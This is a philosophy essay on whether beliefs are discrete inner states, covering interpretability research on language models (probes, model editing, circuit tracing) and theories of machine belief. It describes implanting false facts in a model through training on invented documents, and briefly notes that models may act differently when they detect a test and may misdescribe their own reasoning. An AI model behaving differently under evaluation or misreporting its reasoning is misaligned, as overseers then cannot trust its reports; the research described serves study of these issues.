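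Barrett's scientific case rests partly on the claim that emotions have no distinctive bodily "fingerprints". In 2018 Erika Siegel, Barrett and colleagues combined 202 studies that had measured heart rate, sweating and other bodily responses in adults during laboratory procedures meant to produce particular emotions. Many of the measures rose during emotion, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion, such as anger or fear, from the others. Responses also varied considerably within each emotion category.

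Brain imaging has given a different impression. In 2015 Tor Wager and colleagues, again including Barrett, analysed 148 imaging studies with 2,159 participants. Their statistical model used the locations of brain activity reported in each study to identify which of five emotions the study had examined. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and its accuracy ranged from 43% to 86% depending on the emotion. Each emotion went with its own pattern of activity across many parts of the brain, not with a single region.

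These results are compatible, because the brain may differ between emotions in ways that measurements of the heart and skin do not detect. The imaging result does not show that every case of anger has a shared core. The model classified studies, each of which summarizes many people, and a pattern that is typical of a group may be missing from most of its members. Averages can also hide strong individual responses. If anger raised the heart rate by ten beats a minute in half of a sample and lowered it by ten in the other half, the average change would be zero.

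Ann's anger could still be a particular thing inside her, because the studies that found no bodily fingerprint are about anger as a type. Clocks have no common mechanism, since some use a pendulum, some a quartz crystal and some dripping water, yet each clock is a single physical object. Davidson defended token identity without type identity, which allows the same for anger. The missing fingerprint is evidence against theories that define anger by a fixed bodily response.

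A reliable fingerprint would not establish the opposite conclusion either. Suppose every angry person showed the same pattern of brain activity for a few seconds after an insult. We would learn what occurs in flashes of anger, but not whether Ann's month of anger, including the days when she forgot about Ben, was one state or a series of flashes with a disposition in between. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual people over time.

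### Experiments on belief

The strongest empirical case for discrete inner states concerns belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that a belief is a relation to a stored mental representation structured like a sentence. They think there is no hope left of matching a given belief with one kind of brain state, but they still call beliefs "concrete particulars with causal powers". They object that Schwitzgebel only describes patterns in what people do and feel, whereas psychologists can explain those patterns.

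One of their examples is an old experiment on sorting playing cards. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer errors than people told to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions describe the same 26 cards. If believing that these are the cards to collect were just a disposition to collect them, it would be odd for one group to do worse. The difference makes sense if people hold the instruction in mind as a structured representation, and the slower group's representation contains two negations.

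In another experiment, on inference, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then flashed the number 3 too briefly for anyone to notice, which made people quicker to respond to 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to 3. An association between the two numbers should work in both directions, so the result suggests that the mind follows the form of the sentence even without awareness.

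Dispositionalists can accept both results. The card sorters and the readers had just received a sentence and were using it, so the experiments are good evidence that *thinking* involves structured representations. They are weaker evidence that Ann has a separate stored item for each thing she has believed for years.

Research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash, comes closer to studying lasting beliefs. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as repeatedly giving each of 48 pegs a quarter turn. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterward, all the students, twenty in each group, rated the tasks from −5 to +5.

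| Group | Average rating of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Not asked to lie | −0.45 |
| Paid $20 to lie | −0.05 |
| Paid $1 to lie | +1.35 |

The students who received $20 were not the most favorable about the tasks, as they would have been if rewards simply made people like an activity. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this result by the way several beliefs interact. The students paid $1 believed that they had lied, that they had done so for no good reason, and that they were decent people. These beliefs conflicted, which felt unpleasant. The easiest way to relieve the discomfort was to start believing that the tasks had been fun, because then they had hardly lied. They reasoned this way without noticing it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are states with their own laws, which nobody could infer from our everyday stereotypes.

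Another explanation fits their opponents' view better. In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that the students inferred their opinion of the tasks from their own behavior, as an observer would. An observer would think that someone who praised a task for $20 might have done it for the money, but that someone who praised it for $1 probably liked it. On this account, the students' interpretation of their own behavior shaped what they thought. Later evidence that people feel uncomfortable in such situations favors the dissonance explanation, at least in some cases.

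The effect may also be less dependable than it once seemed. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a related procedure, in which 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories wrote essays against their own views. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than people who feel obliged to write, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. Although the study did not repeat the 1959 experiment, its result makes it harder to speak of "laws of dissonance".

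### One stored belief or two

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also have an answer to the case of Geraldine. They think the mind stores beliefs in separate groups, or fragments, which need not be consistent. Geraldine believes that Adam smokes and also believes that he does not. One belief guides her when he comes home late, and the other when she defends him. While she works on her client's accounts, she still has both. They add that dissonance explains why she is so hard on her friend. Talk of teenagers and drugs activates her conflicting beliefs, and condemning someone else relieves the discomfort.

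Davidson had also divided the mind to explain irrationality, but he did not claim that the parts were separate stores. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, doubts that it helps to say that someone believes both a claim and its opposite. To make sense of this, we have to explain that she acts differently in different situations, and that explanation already describes her dispositions. He allows that she might have contradictory *representations*, but denies that having a representation is the same as having a belief.

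Forgetting also challenges the idea that mental states have sharp boundaries. In college, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Over the years he lost the ability to recall it, and later the ability to pick it out of a list. There was no moment at which the belief disappeared. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a representation can remain in storage while it becomes harder to retrieve. This reply has some force, since psychologists can test recall and recognition separately. It implies that there may be a definite fact about whether the name is still stored, even when there is no definite answer to whether he "still knows" it.

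Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose a test for beliefs that people have never considered. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than 127. If only the first belief is stored, people should agree to it faster, because they have to infer the second. They admit that response times alone cannot settle individual cases, since recalling a password one has not used for years can take longer than making an easy inference.

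Their view leads to some surprising claims. According to Schwitzgebel, Mandelbaum holds that if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you will believe it, even though you reject it as absurd, because your mind stores the statement before evaluating it. You then believe both that dogs are made of paper and that they are not. The evidence for such automatic believing is disputed. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, interrupted people who were learning whether statements were true or false. The interruption made them worse at remembering that a statement was false when its falsity was uninformative, but not when it was informative, as it would be to learn that someone is *not* a smoker. This suggests that people can understand a statement without first accepting it.

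The two approaches also have different implications for psychologists who study children. If a belief is a stored representation, a given child should first have it at a particular age, and tests that give different ages for that child cannot all be sound. Schwitzgebel expects good tests to give different ages. A child who is learning that other people can be mistaken may look in the right direction at one age, answer questions correctly at another, and apply the idea in play at a third. On his view, it is wrong to ask which test shows when the child *really* understood.

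Schwitzgebel uses extraversion to answer the charge that a superficial account explains too little. Something inside extraverted people no doubt explains why they enjoy parties, but it would be rash to assume that each of them has a switch set to "E", and even more rash to define extraversion as having such a switch. He thinks the theory of stored sentences is just as premature. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) adds that the theory's defenders cannot say which of many nearly equivalent representations a person is acting on. When Joe walks to the fridge, for example, they cannot say whether he had stored "there is beer in the fridge", "there is beer in the kitchen" or "the beer is where it usually is".

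The experiments seem to make it very likely that some representations are stored, but they leave open how closely these match the beliefs that people ascribe to one another. Further research could settle this. In another blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel writes that he would abandon dispositionalism the day scientists found the structure that a person has if she believes that her daughter is at school.

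## Looking for beliefs inside language models, 2022 to 2026

Nobody can examine a living brain closely enough to look for the kind of structure that would make Schwitzgebel abandon dispositionalism. But researchers can read and change every number in a language model, a neural network that produces text. If beliefs are discrete inner states, whether a model has beliefs depends on what those numbers do.

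*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives another reason for looking inside language models. Economists can find out how likely someone thinks rain is by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can stop a model partway through a sentence, alter it, and restart it from exactly the same state.

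A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In each of its many layers, the model adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list and transforms the result. It uses the final list to assign a probability to every possible next token, so after "New Orleans is in" a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. The numbers in these lists are the model's *activations*, which change with every text. The strengths of the model's connections are its *weights*, which stay the same once training ends.

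In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) relates the difference between activations and weights to the difference between occurrent and standing mental states. A judgment the model is making now would be in its activations, and a belief it has all the time would be in its weights. The 1990 argument that a small network had no functionally discrete beliefs was about weights. Much of the newer research examines activations, so it does not answer that argument directly.

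### Reading a proposition off the activity

A *probe* is a small separate program that receives a model's activations but not the text that produced them. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the model many statements that they already know to be true or false and record the activations **h** at one layer. They then choose the numbers **w** and *b* so that the formula

P(true | **h**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

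gives high values for the true statements and low values for the false ones. The list **w** picks out a direction in the space of possible activations. If the formula also works for new statements, the activations carry information about truth.

In the best-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. From the model's activations, their probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses this as a central example but also explains how such a result could mislead. Even if the activations recorded only the list of moves, a powerful probe might learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the board from the moves. This is one reason to prefer probes as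 simple as the formula above, which can compute little on their own.

Probes for truth have had a harder history. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recount how Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular probes on the negations of the statements used to train them. The probes did worse than chance. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggested that models use two directions, one for truth in general and one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. In a simplified version of this picture, the activations for a statement are

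**h** = *t***g** + *tp***s**,

where *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and **g** and **s** are perpendicular. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction **g** + **s**. The score it gives a new statement is then

(**g** + **s**)·**h** = *t*(|**g**|² + *p*|**s**|²).

If **g** has length 1 and **s** has length 2, an affirmative statement scores 5*t* and a negated one −3*t*, so the probe would classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Training the probe on both kinds of statement allows it to find **g** alone.

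Even a probe that handles negation may be detecting something other than truth. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that nearly all the true statements in such a dataset may also be reasonable, or widely believed by experts. A probe that detected either of those properties would pass the same test.

### Changing the activity

High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information a probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. In the Othello model, they altered the activations to correspond to a different color on one square, and the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board.

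Millière and Buckner describe how the two methods together could reveal an error in what a model represents. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe shows that the activations mark the subject as plural, and changing only that mark makes the model choose the right verb, it is reasonable to say that the model misrepresented the subject. But they think the methods cannot by themselves show what makes a marking correct or mistaken. That also requires a theory of what the state is *for*, perhaps based on the training that selected it.

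The Othello result gives some support to the view that mental states are discrete inner states. Researchers could change one square's color in the model's activations and get sensible moves for the new position, whereas nobody could find a part of the 1990 network that represented only "Dogs have fur". However, the activations for a square last only while the model processes a game, so they are more like seeing the board than like a belief someone has held for years. Later research suggested that the model computes the board using many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent procedure.

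Circuit tracing, which follows the steps between a model's input and its output, comes closer to identifying stored beliefs. In 2025 researchers applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model answered some questions by combining facts it had stored separately. If researchers can tell which stored facts contributed to an answer, they can ask which of two beliefs led a model to a conclusion, the same question raised about a person in the story of Inspector Clouseau. But researchers using this method study a simplified replacement for parts of the original network, so their findings depend on how faithful the replacement is.

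### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers argues that researchers need to find whole propositions and the attitudes a system has toward them. If they find only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If they find the proposition that a war has begun, they still need to know whether the system takes it to be true or has it as a goal. He calls this work *propositional interpretability*, and its long-term aim *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment (with confidence 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 would win, and then the goal of making that move.

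The project resembles radical interpretation, but Davidson's interpreter had only behavior as evidence. In 1974 David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. No one could ever do this in practice for a person, but Chalmers thinks something like it is becoming practical for AI systems, because researchers can know almost everything about the computation.

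Current methods fall well short of a log. A standard probe can check only propositions researchers have already thought of. Sparse auto-encoders, which describe a model's activity using a few active features from a very long list, can find features researchers did not expect. Chalmers describes a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that used a list of 34 million features, with only around a hundred active at a time. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. However, just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Chalmers thinks the method is better suited to finding concepts than propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues moved closer to finding propositions by identifying how a model links a name to a country, which allowed a probe to recover the claim that Greg lives in Italy.

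Models that write out their reasoning already produce sentences that look like log entries, but these sentences often omit or misdescribe what led to the answer.

A complete log may also be impossible. Anyone who believes it is raining seems to believe that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Ben is in Peru, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgments, or the most significant attitudes. He adds that his program does not require a language of thought, since a system could have beliefs and goals even if it was not designed around them. A log could therefore be accurate even if no separate part of the machine corresponded to each line. Such a log would fall short of what Fodor wanted, but Jackson and Pettit could accept it.

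To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers also allows *generalized* attitudes. In this sense, even a thermostat may represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. Finding such states in a language model would not show that the model had the kind of beliefs people have.

### Standards for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like state. They are looking for a way a model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to generate text.

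*Accuracy* means that most of what the model marks as true is true, at least on subjects where we would expect it to be right. *Coherence* means that the marks are consistent with each other, so if the model marks a statement as true, it marks the negation as false. *Uniformity* means that the same mark works in different domains. If researchers needed separate probes for geography and cooking, they would have found two useful signals but not a general mark of truth. *Use* means that the mark helps determine the model's output.

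A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the more fully it does so, the more helpful it is to call it belief-like. *Are language models rational? (2024)* makes a related point about what the requirements are meant to capture, which is that carrying information is not enough for belief. Minds contain other representations too, and beliefs differ from these in the standard of correctness that applies to them.

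The four requirements don't include functional discreteness. A model could meet all four while using all its weights every time it computes a mark of truth for a sentence it reads. Such a mark would resemble the pattern of hidden activity that Ramsey and colleagues rejected in 1990 because it disappears as soon as the network stops processing the sentence. Someone who thinks a standing belief must be a separate stored item will therefore want more evidence than a good truth probe can provide.

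Goldstein and Levinstein think that having beliefs and desires takes two things, internal representations and dispositions to act. For representations, they examine the main requirements that philosophers have proposed:

- The system has internal states that carry information about the world.
- These states affect what the system does.
- They take part in recognizable patterns of reasoning.
- Relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent.
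- They owe their role to some process of selection.

The Othello experiments bear on the first three. For the fourth, they cite a study of GPT-3, a model trained only on text. After it was given examples that paired names for reds with numerical color codes, it could match names for blues to their codes. For the fifth, they argue that training selects weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps useful traits. They conclude there is strong evidence that language models represent the world.

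They find the evidence about action inconclusive. To have desires, a system must behave consistently enough for goals to explain what it does, but a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. They consider two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. The first reply would make the boundaries of a machine's beliefs depend on where a conversation starts and stops.

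The 2024 preprint of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper used the same two conditions and reached the same verdict. The 2026 version adds the work on circuit tracing and a discussion of coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. They regard this as striking new evidence of goal-directed behavior, but they list reasons for caution. Users set the agents' goals, several stages of training and instruction may influence an agent in conflicting ways, and an agent without lasting memory starts over each session. The point about memory is the weakest, because an agent that can save files can leave notes for its next session. Such notes could hold some of the agent's beliefs, by Clark and Chalmers's reasoning about Otto's notebook.

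The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that nobody has a belief unless they can revise it in response to strong evidence. This suggests an objection to attributing beliefs to language models, since a model's weights do not change when a user corrects it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations do change, because it adapts to what it reads during a conversation. On this view, a model could have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones.

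### Changing one stored claim

Research on *model editing* tests the weights more directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found that activity in a middle layer of the model GPT-J was especially important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then changed the weights there so that the model answered "Rome". Chalmers notes that the edited model also gave people who wanted to see the tower travel advice that fit its new location. But he adds that the edit did not work in reverse, since a prompt beginning "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

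Methods of this kind treat part of a layer as a table that returns a value **v** when it receives a key **k**, so that *W***k** = **v**, where *W* contains the weights. To make one key **k*** return a new value **v***, the simplest change is

Δ*W* = (**v*** − *W***k***)**k***ᵀ / (**k***·**k***).

The output for any other key **k** then changes by

Δ*W***k** = (**v*** − *W***k***) × (**k***·**k**) / (**k***·**k***).

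If the two keys are perpendicular, the second fraction is zero and the other fact's output does not change. If the fraction is 0.3, the other fact's output shifts by 30% of the change intended for the first. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer that stores more than *d* facts cannot give them all perpendicular keys, though most of the overlaps may be small.

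Engineers have since tried to predict and limit this damage. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos (2026)* measures how similar a model's internal representations of two facts are to predict which facts an edit will disturb. The disturbed facts can seem unrelated to the edited one. Some changes to other facts are desirable. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization (2026)* gives the example of an edit that changes the president of the United States, which should also change the First Lady but not the capital or the currency.

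AlphaEdit is designed to edit a language model while protecting the facts already stored in it. *SUIT (2025)* introduces a rival method and compares it with AlphaEdit and an older method, MEMIT, on 100 single edits about well-known subjects.

| Method | Correct on logical consequences of the edit | Correct on other facts about the subject that should not change |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.8% | 22.0% |
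| AlphaEdit | 21.0% | 59.7% |
| SUIT | 25.7% | 50.0% |

A discrete belief can still be connected to other beliefs. If Ann learns that Ben never repeated her secret, she should stop believing that he owes her an apology but still believe that he works at a bank. The edits missed too many related facts that should have changed and altered too many others that should have stayed the same. This is some evidence that the models do not store facts as separate items, but it is not conclusive, because the facts might be separate in a way that the editing methods do not account for.

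In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried three methods of implanting false claims in the model Llama 3.3 70B. They tested 24 claims, one at a time. Some were plausible news, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One method gave the model a persuasive instruction at the start of each conversation, and another used AlphaEdit. The third trained the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted. Without precautions such as including the ordinary pages, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

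AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim but not the rest. Training on documents usually worked much better. A model trained on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher figure when writing software for an oven. Most of the implanted claims persisted when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against the claims for four turns.

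The successful method used sets of documents, each describing a world in which the claim was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences, rather than inserting a single sentence. Davidson would have expected this, since he thought that what a belief is about depends on its place among many others. But a follower of Fodor can reply that the method might have inserted many separate sentences together. The experiment shows that an isolated edit is a poor way to produce something like a belief, but it doesn't show that the result has no parts.

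The claim about gravity was less stable. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text containing it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model stored both claims and used a different one in each setting. Schwitzgebel could say it was in between believing the law and not believing it, as Geraldine is about her son.

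### The same direction in different conversations

If a direction in a model's activations marks what the model takes to be true, it should keep that meaning as a conversation goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They fitted a probe to yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question *q*, they compared the probe's score φ for the correct answer with its score for the wrong one, and added up the differences:

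margin = Σ [φ(*q*, correct answer) − φ(*q*, wrong answer)].

A positive margin means that the correct answers score higher overall, and a negative one that the wrong answers do.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The margin became negative. The probe might only have been detecting which answer was expected at that moment, so they trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. They then gave the model written conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, the AI character discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it praises the power of chakras, supposed centers of energy in the body, and ends by describing itself as a god.

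With the improved probe, the margin for general facts stayed positive, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers also changed:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
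| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The figures for chakras are the clearer ones, because people disagree about some of the answers concerning consciousness.

When the model played two characters arguing about whether they were conscious, the marking switched back and forth with the speaker. It changed much less when the model had merely written a science-fiction story on a similar theme. Lampinen and colleagues think the changes reflect the role the model is playing, not what it knows or believes. If so, the direction marks something closer to what counts as true for the character now speaking, rather than what the model believes. The two usually coincide when no conversation has come before. The experiment did not find a steadier state deeper in the model, though an insulationist can still hope that one exists.

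The result also matters for interventions, because the same change to the activations sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and they measured the activations after the model had received an answer, so they could not show that the direction they had found caused the answers. The effect was weaker in a smaller Gemma model, and the smallest showed little change, which suggests that the effect may grow with model size.

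### Why behavior still matters

Friedman and Duede argue that examining a model's internal activity cannot reveal what a state means unless researchers also study how the model behaves in many settings. They distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A lawyer may treat a client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says, fits with her other claims in court, and covers many topics, so it could satisfy most of the requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief. It differs from belief because it depends on what is at stake and would lapse when the trial ended, but one has to see what she says elsewhere to discover this.

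The experiments on implanted claims support them. Slocum and colleagues found that an ordinary truth probe classified most claims as true whether the model had learned them from documents or from an instruction at the start of the conversation. The model behaved differently in the two cases, often giving up the claims from the instruction under pressure. A more demanding probe distinguished most implanted false claims from true ones, but the researchers note that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it.

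Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers first studied the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. They realized only after watching the fish hunt that such signals came from other fish, while prey produced local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede recommend studying language models in a similar way, by varying their training, prompts, tools and how much of a conversation they retain.

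Their criticism is strongest against studies that rely on probes alone. Researchers who intervene on a model's internal states already use behavior as evidence, as do those who require a belief-like state to affect the output. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavior can also mislead, because a model may act differently when it detects a test. Block's machine would pass any conversational test covered by its table of stored replies, but looking inside would show that it only retrieves them.

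An insulationist can accept their main point, because needing behavior to identify an inner state does not make the state any less inner. An insulationist will find it harder to accept that two identical models might have different beliefs because of their surroundings. Chalmers allows for this when he discusses Putnam's Twin Earth. If externalism is true, a complete record of a model's computation may not show whether its word "water" refers to H₂O, and an interpreter would also need to know where the model's text came from.

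## Interpreting artificial systems as believers, 2023 to 2026

If beliefs are patterns in what a system says and does, a language model could have beliefs even if researchers find no separate beliefs among its weights. Since 2023, several philosophers have argued in this way that some artificial systems already believe things. Others agree that it is useful to talk as if they do, but doubt that such talk is literally true.

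### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, base their case on *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues that placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a written backstory. The program recorded what happened to the agent as ordinary sentences in a file called the memory stream. It used the language model GPT-3.5 to rate how important each memory was, choose the relevant ones, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the next day. The agent could revise the plan if something unexpected happened.

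One agent's backstory gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident of the town, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little besides the party explains what these conversations had in common.

They compare this behavior with the main theories of belief. According to *narrow dispositionalism*, belief depends on dispositions to act and reason, not on conscious feelings. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it, and one's other beliefs, were true. Because each definition relies on the other, we have to look for beliefs and desires together. The party planner seems to have both, on this theory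 and on interpretationism. On Schwitzgebel's theory, belief also involves conscious experience, so a language agent without consciousness would be at best a borderline believer.

These theories may count too many systems as believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs, and that some forms of interpretationism might attribute beliefs to thermometers. Their remedy is Dennett's requirement that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. Anyone who understands a thermometer gains nothing by supposing that it believes the room is cold. The party planner is a less certain case because someone typed in its goal. But knowing the program is not enough to predict what the agent will say to the next resident, and it helps to ask what the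 agent has found out so far.

Language agents are an odd example for interpretationists to use, because they also come close to Fodor's picture of the mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory stream. If so, the agent's beliefs would be functionally discrete, because a programmer could delete one sentence and leave the rest, or check which sentences the model had received before the agent acted. However, a sentence has no effect until the language model processes it, and the result depends on the model's weights. Much of what the agent takes for granted, such as that parties have guests, is not written in the memory stream.

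### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a bolder conclusion without relying on any theory of belief. Their argument is roughly this:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If we ask for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
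3. Answering is a kind of action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.
4. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, though they set aside whether it is conscious. For their purposes, the links in the second and third steps only need to be reasonable inferences, not definitions.

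Someone who doubts that ChatGPT has a mind will object that the first step assumes what is in dispute, because ChatGPT only produces text that looks like an answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are black boxes too, that we learn a great deal about one another's minds without examining any neurons, and that there is no reason to expect machines to be different. But Block's look-up table would also seem to answer questions, so this kind of observation can mislead. It is a reasonable starting point only if evidence about how a system works can later overturn the conclusions drawn from it.

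A critic who is certain that ChatGPT has no goals can also run the argument in reverse, inferring that it has no intentions, performs no actions and therefore answers no questions. The original argument will persuade only people who are more confident that ChatGPT answers questions than that it lacks goals.

### Belief with an asterisk

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel now calls his account of belief *superficialism* because it disregards how a brain or a program is built. On a purely behavioral version, a piece of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act exactly like someone who believes this. Schwitzgebel's own version also counts conscious experience as part of the surface.

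Schwitzgebel supports superficialism by imagining two friends, Trina and Jordan, who act, feel and reason in the same way about plaid dungarees but have very different internal structures. If "belief" applied only to Trina's structure, people would need a second word for Jordan's state and a third for what the two have in common. The third word would be the most useful, because we could use it to predict that neither friend would want the dungarees as a birthday present. Schwitzgebel concludes that this is what people meant, or should have meant, by "belief". The example does show that such a word would be useful, but that doesn't establish that "belief" is the word. People might also find it useful to have a word for everything that looks like gold, even though "gold" doesn't mean that.

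Schwitzgebel does not expect people to agree any time soon about whether machines are conscious. He therefore introduces *belief\**, which requires the right behavior and reasoning but no experience. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly:

- it consistently says so when someone asks;
- it often says so, or says things that fit, when this matters to another topic;
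- it rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies something that plainly follows from it;
- it draws obvious conclusions from it when they are relevant;
- it continues to do all this unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

In early 2025 Schwitzgebel found that chatbots met these conditions on matters of common knowledge but not in general. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes said that waffles were better than eggs and sometimes that eggs were better. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

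The models Schwitzgebel tested are now old, and current models probably believe\* many more things. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that ascribing beliefs was not necessarily useful for describing early language models, but that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for such descriptions to predict their behavior well. It also warns against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the same mechanisms as people.

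Schwitzgebel thinks robots will make this way of talking hard to avoid. Suppose someone moves a patient's pills while the nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot comes back and goes to the old drawer. People will naturally say that it thinks the pills are still there. He predicts that they will gradually drop the asterisk, until "belief" means what "belief\*" means now. He thinks such a robot would be at best an in-between case of belief in today's sense of the word.

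### Quasi-beliefs and cognitive graphs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also introduces a new term in order to postpone the question. Let I(*s*, *p*) mean that system *s* is behaviorally interpretable as believing that *p*, so that this interpretation makes sense of what *s* does and helps to predict it in a wide range of cases. Interpretationists and Chalmers then make different use of the same condition:

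- Interpretationism: *s* believes that *p* if and only if I(*s*, *p*).
- Chalmers: *s* *quasi-believes* that *p* if and only if I(*s*, *p*).

The first is a theory that could be false, whereas the second only defines a term, so people with different theories can agree that a chatbot quasi-believes that a file is in a certain folder, and can predict that it will look there. An interpretationist will add that this is a real belief. Fodor would ask whether the chatbot has an inner sentence with that content, and Schwitzgebel would ask about conscious experience.

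The definition of quasi-belief allows a subject to really hold the belief too. Ann quasi-believes that Ben broke his word, because her behavior can be interpreted that way, and she also really believes it. Saying that a chatbot has quasi-beliefs therefore doesn't imply that it lacks beliefs, though the prefix is easy to misread that way.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Yet ELIZA seems to differ from a modern language model in more than degree. Congdon concludes that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model's beliefs are real. Chalmers has a good answer to the narrower objection about ELIZA. The program might ask about someone's father, but it would take no account of the answer, so the supposed desire predicts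 very little.

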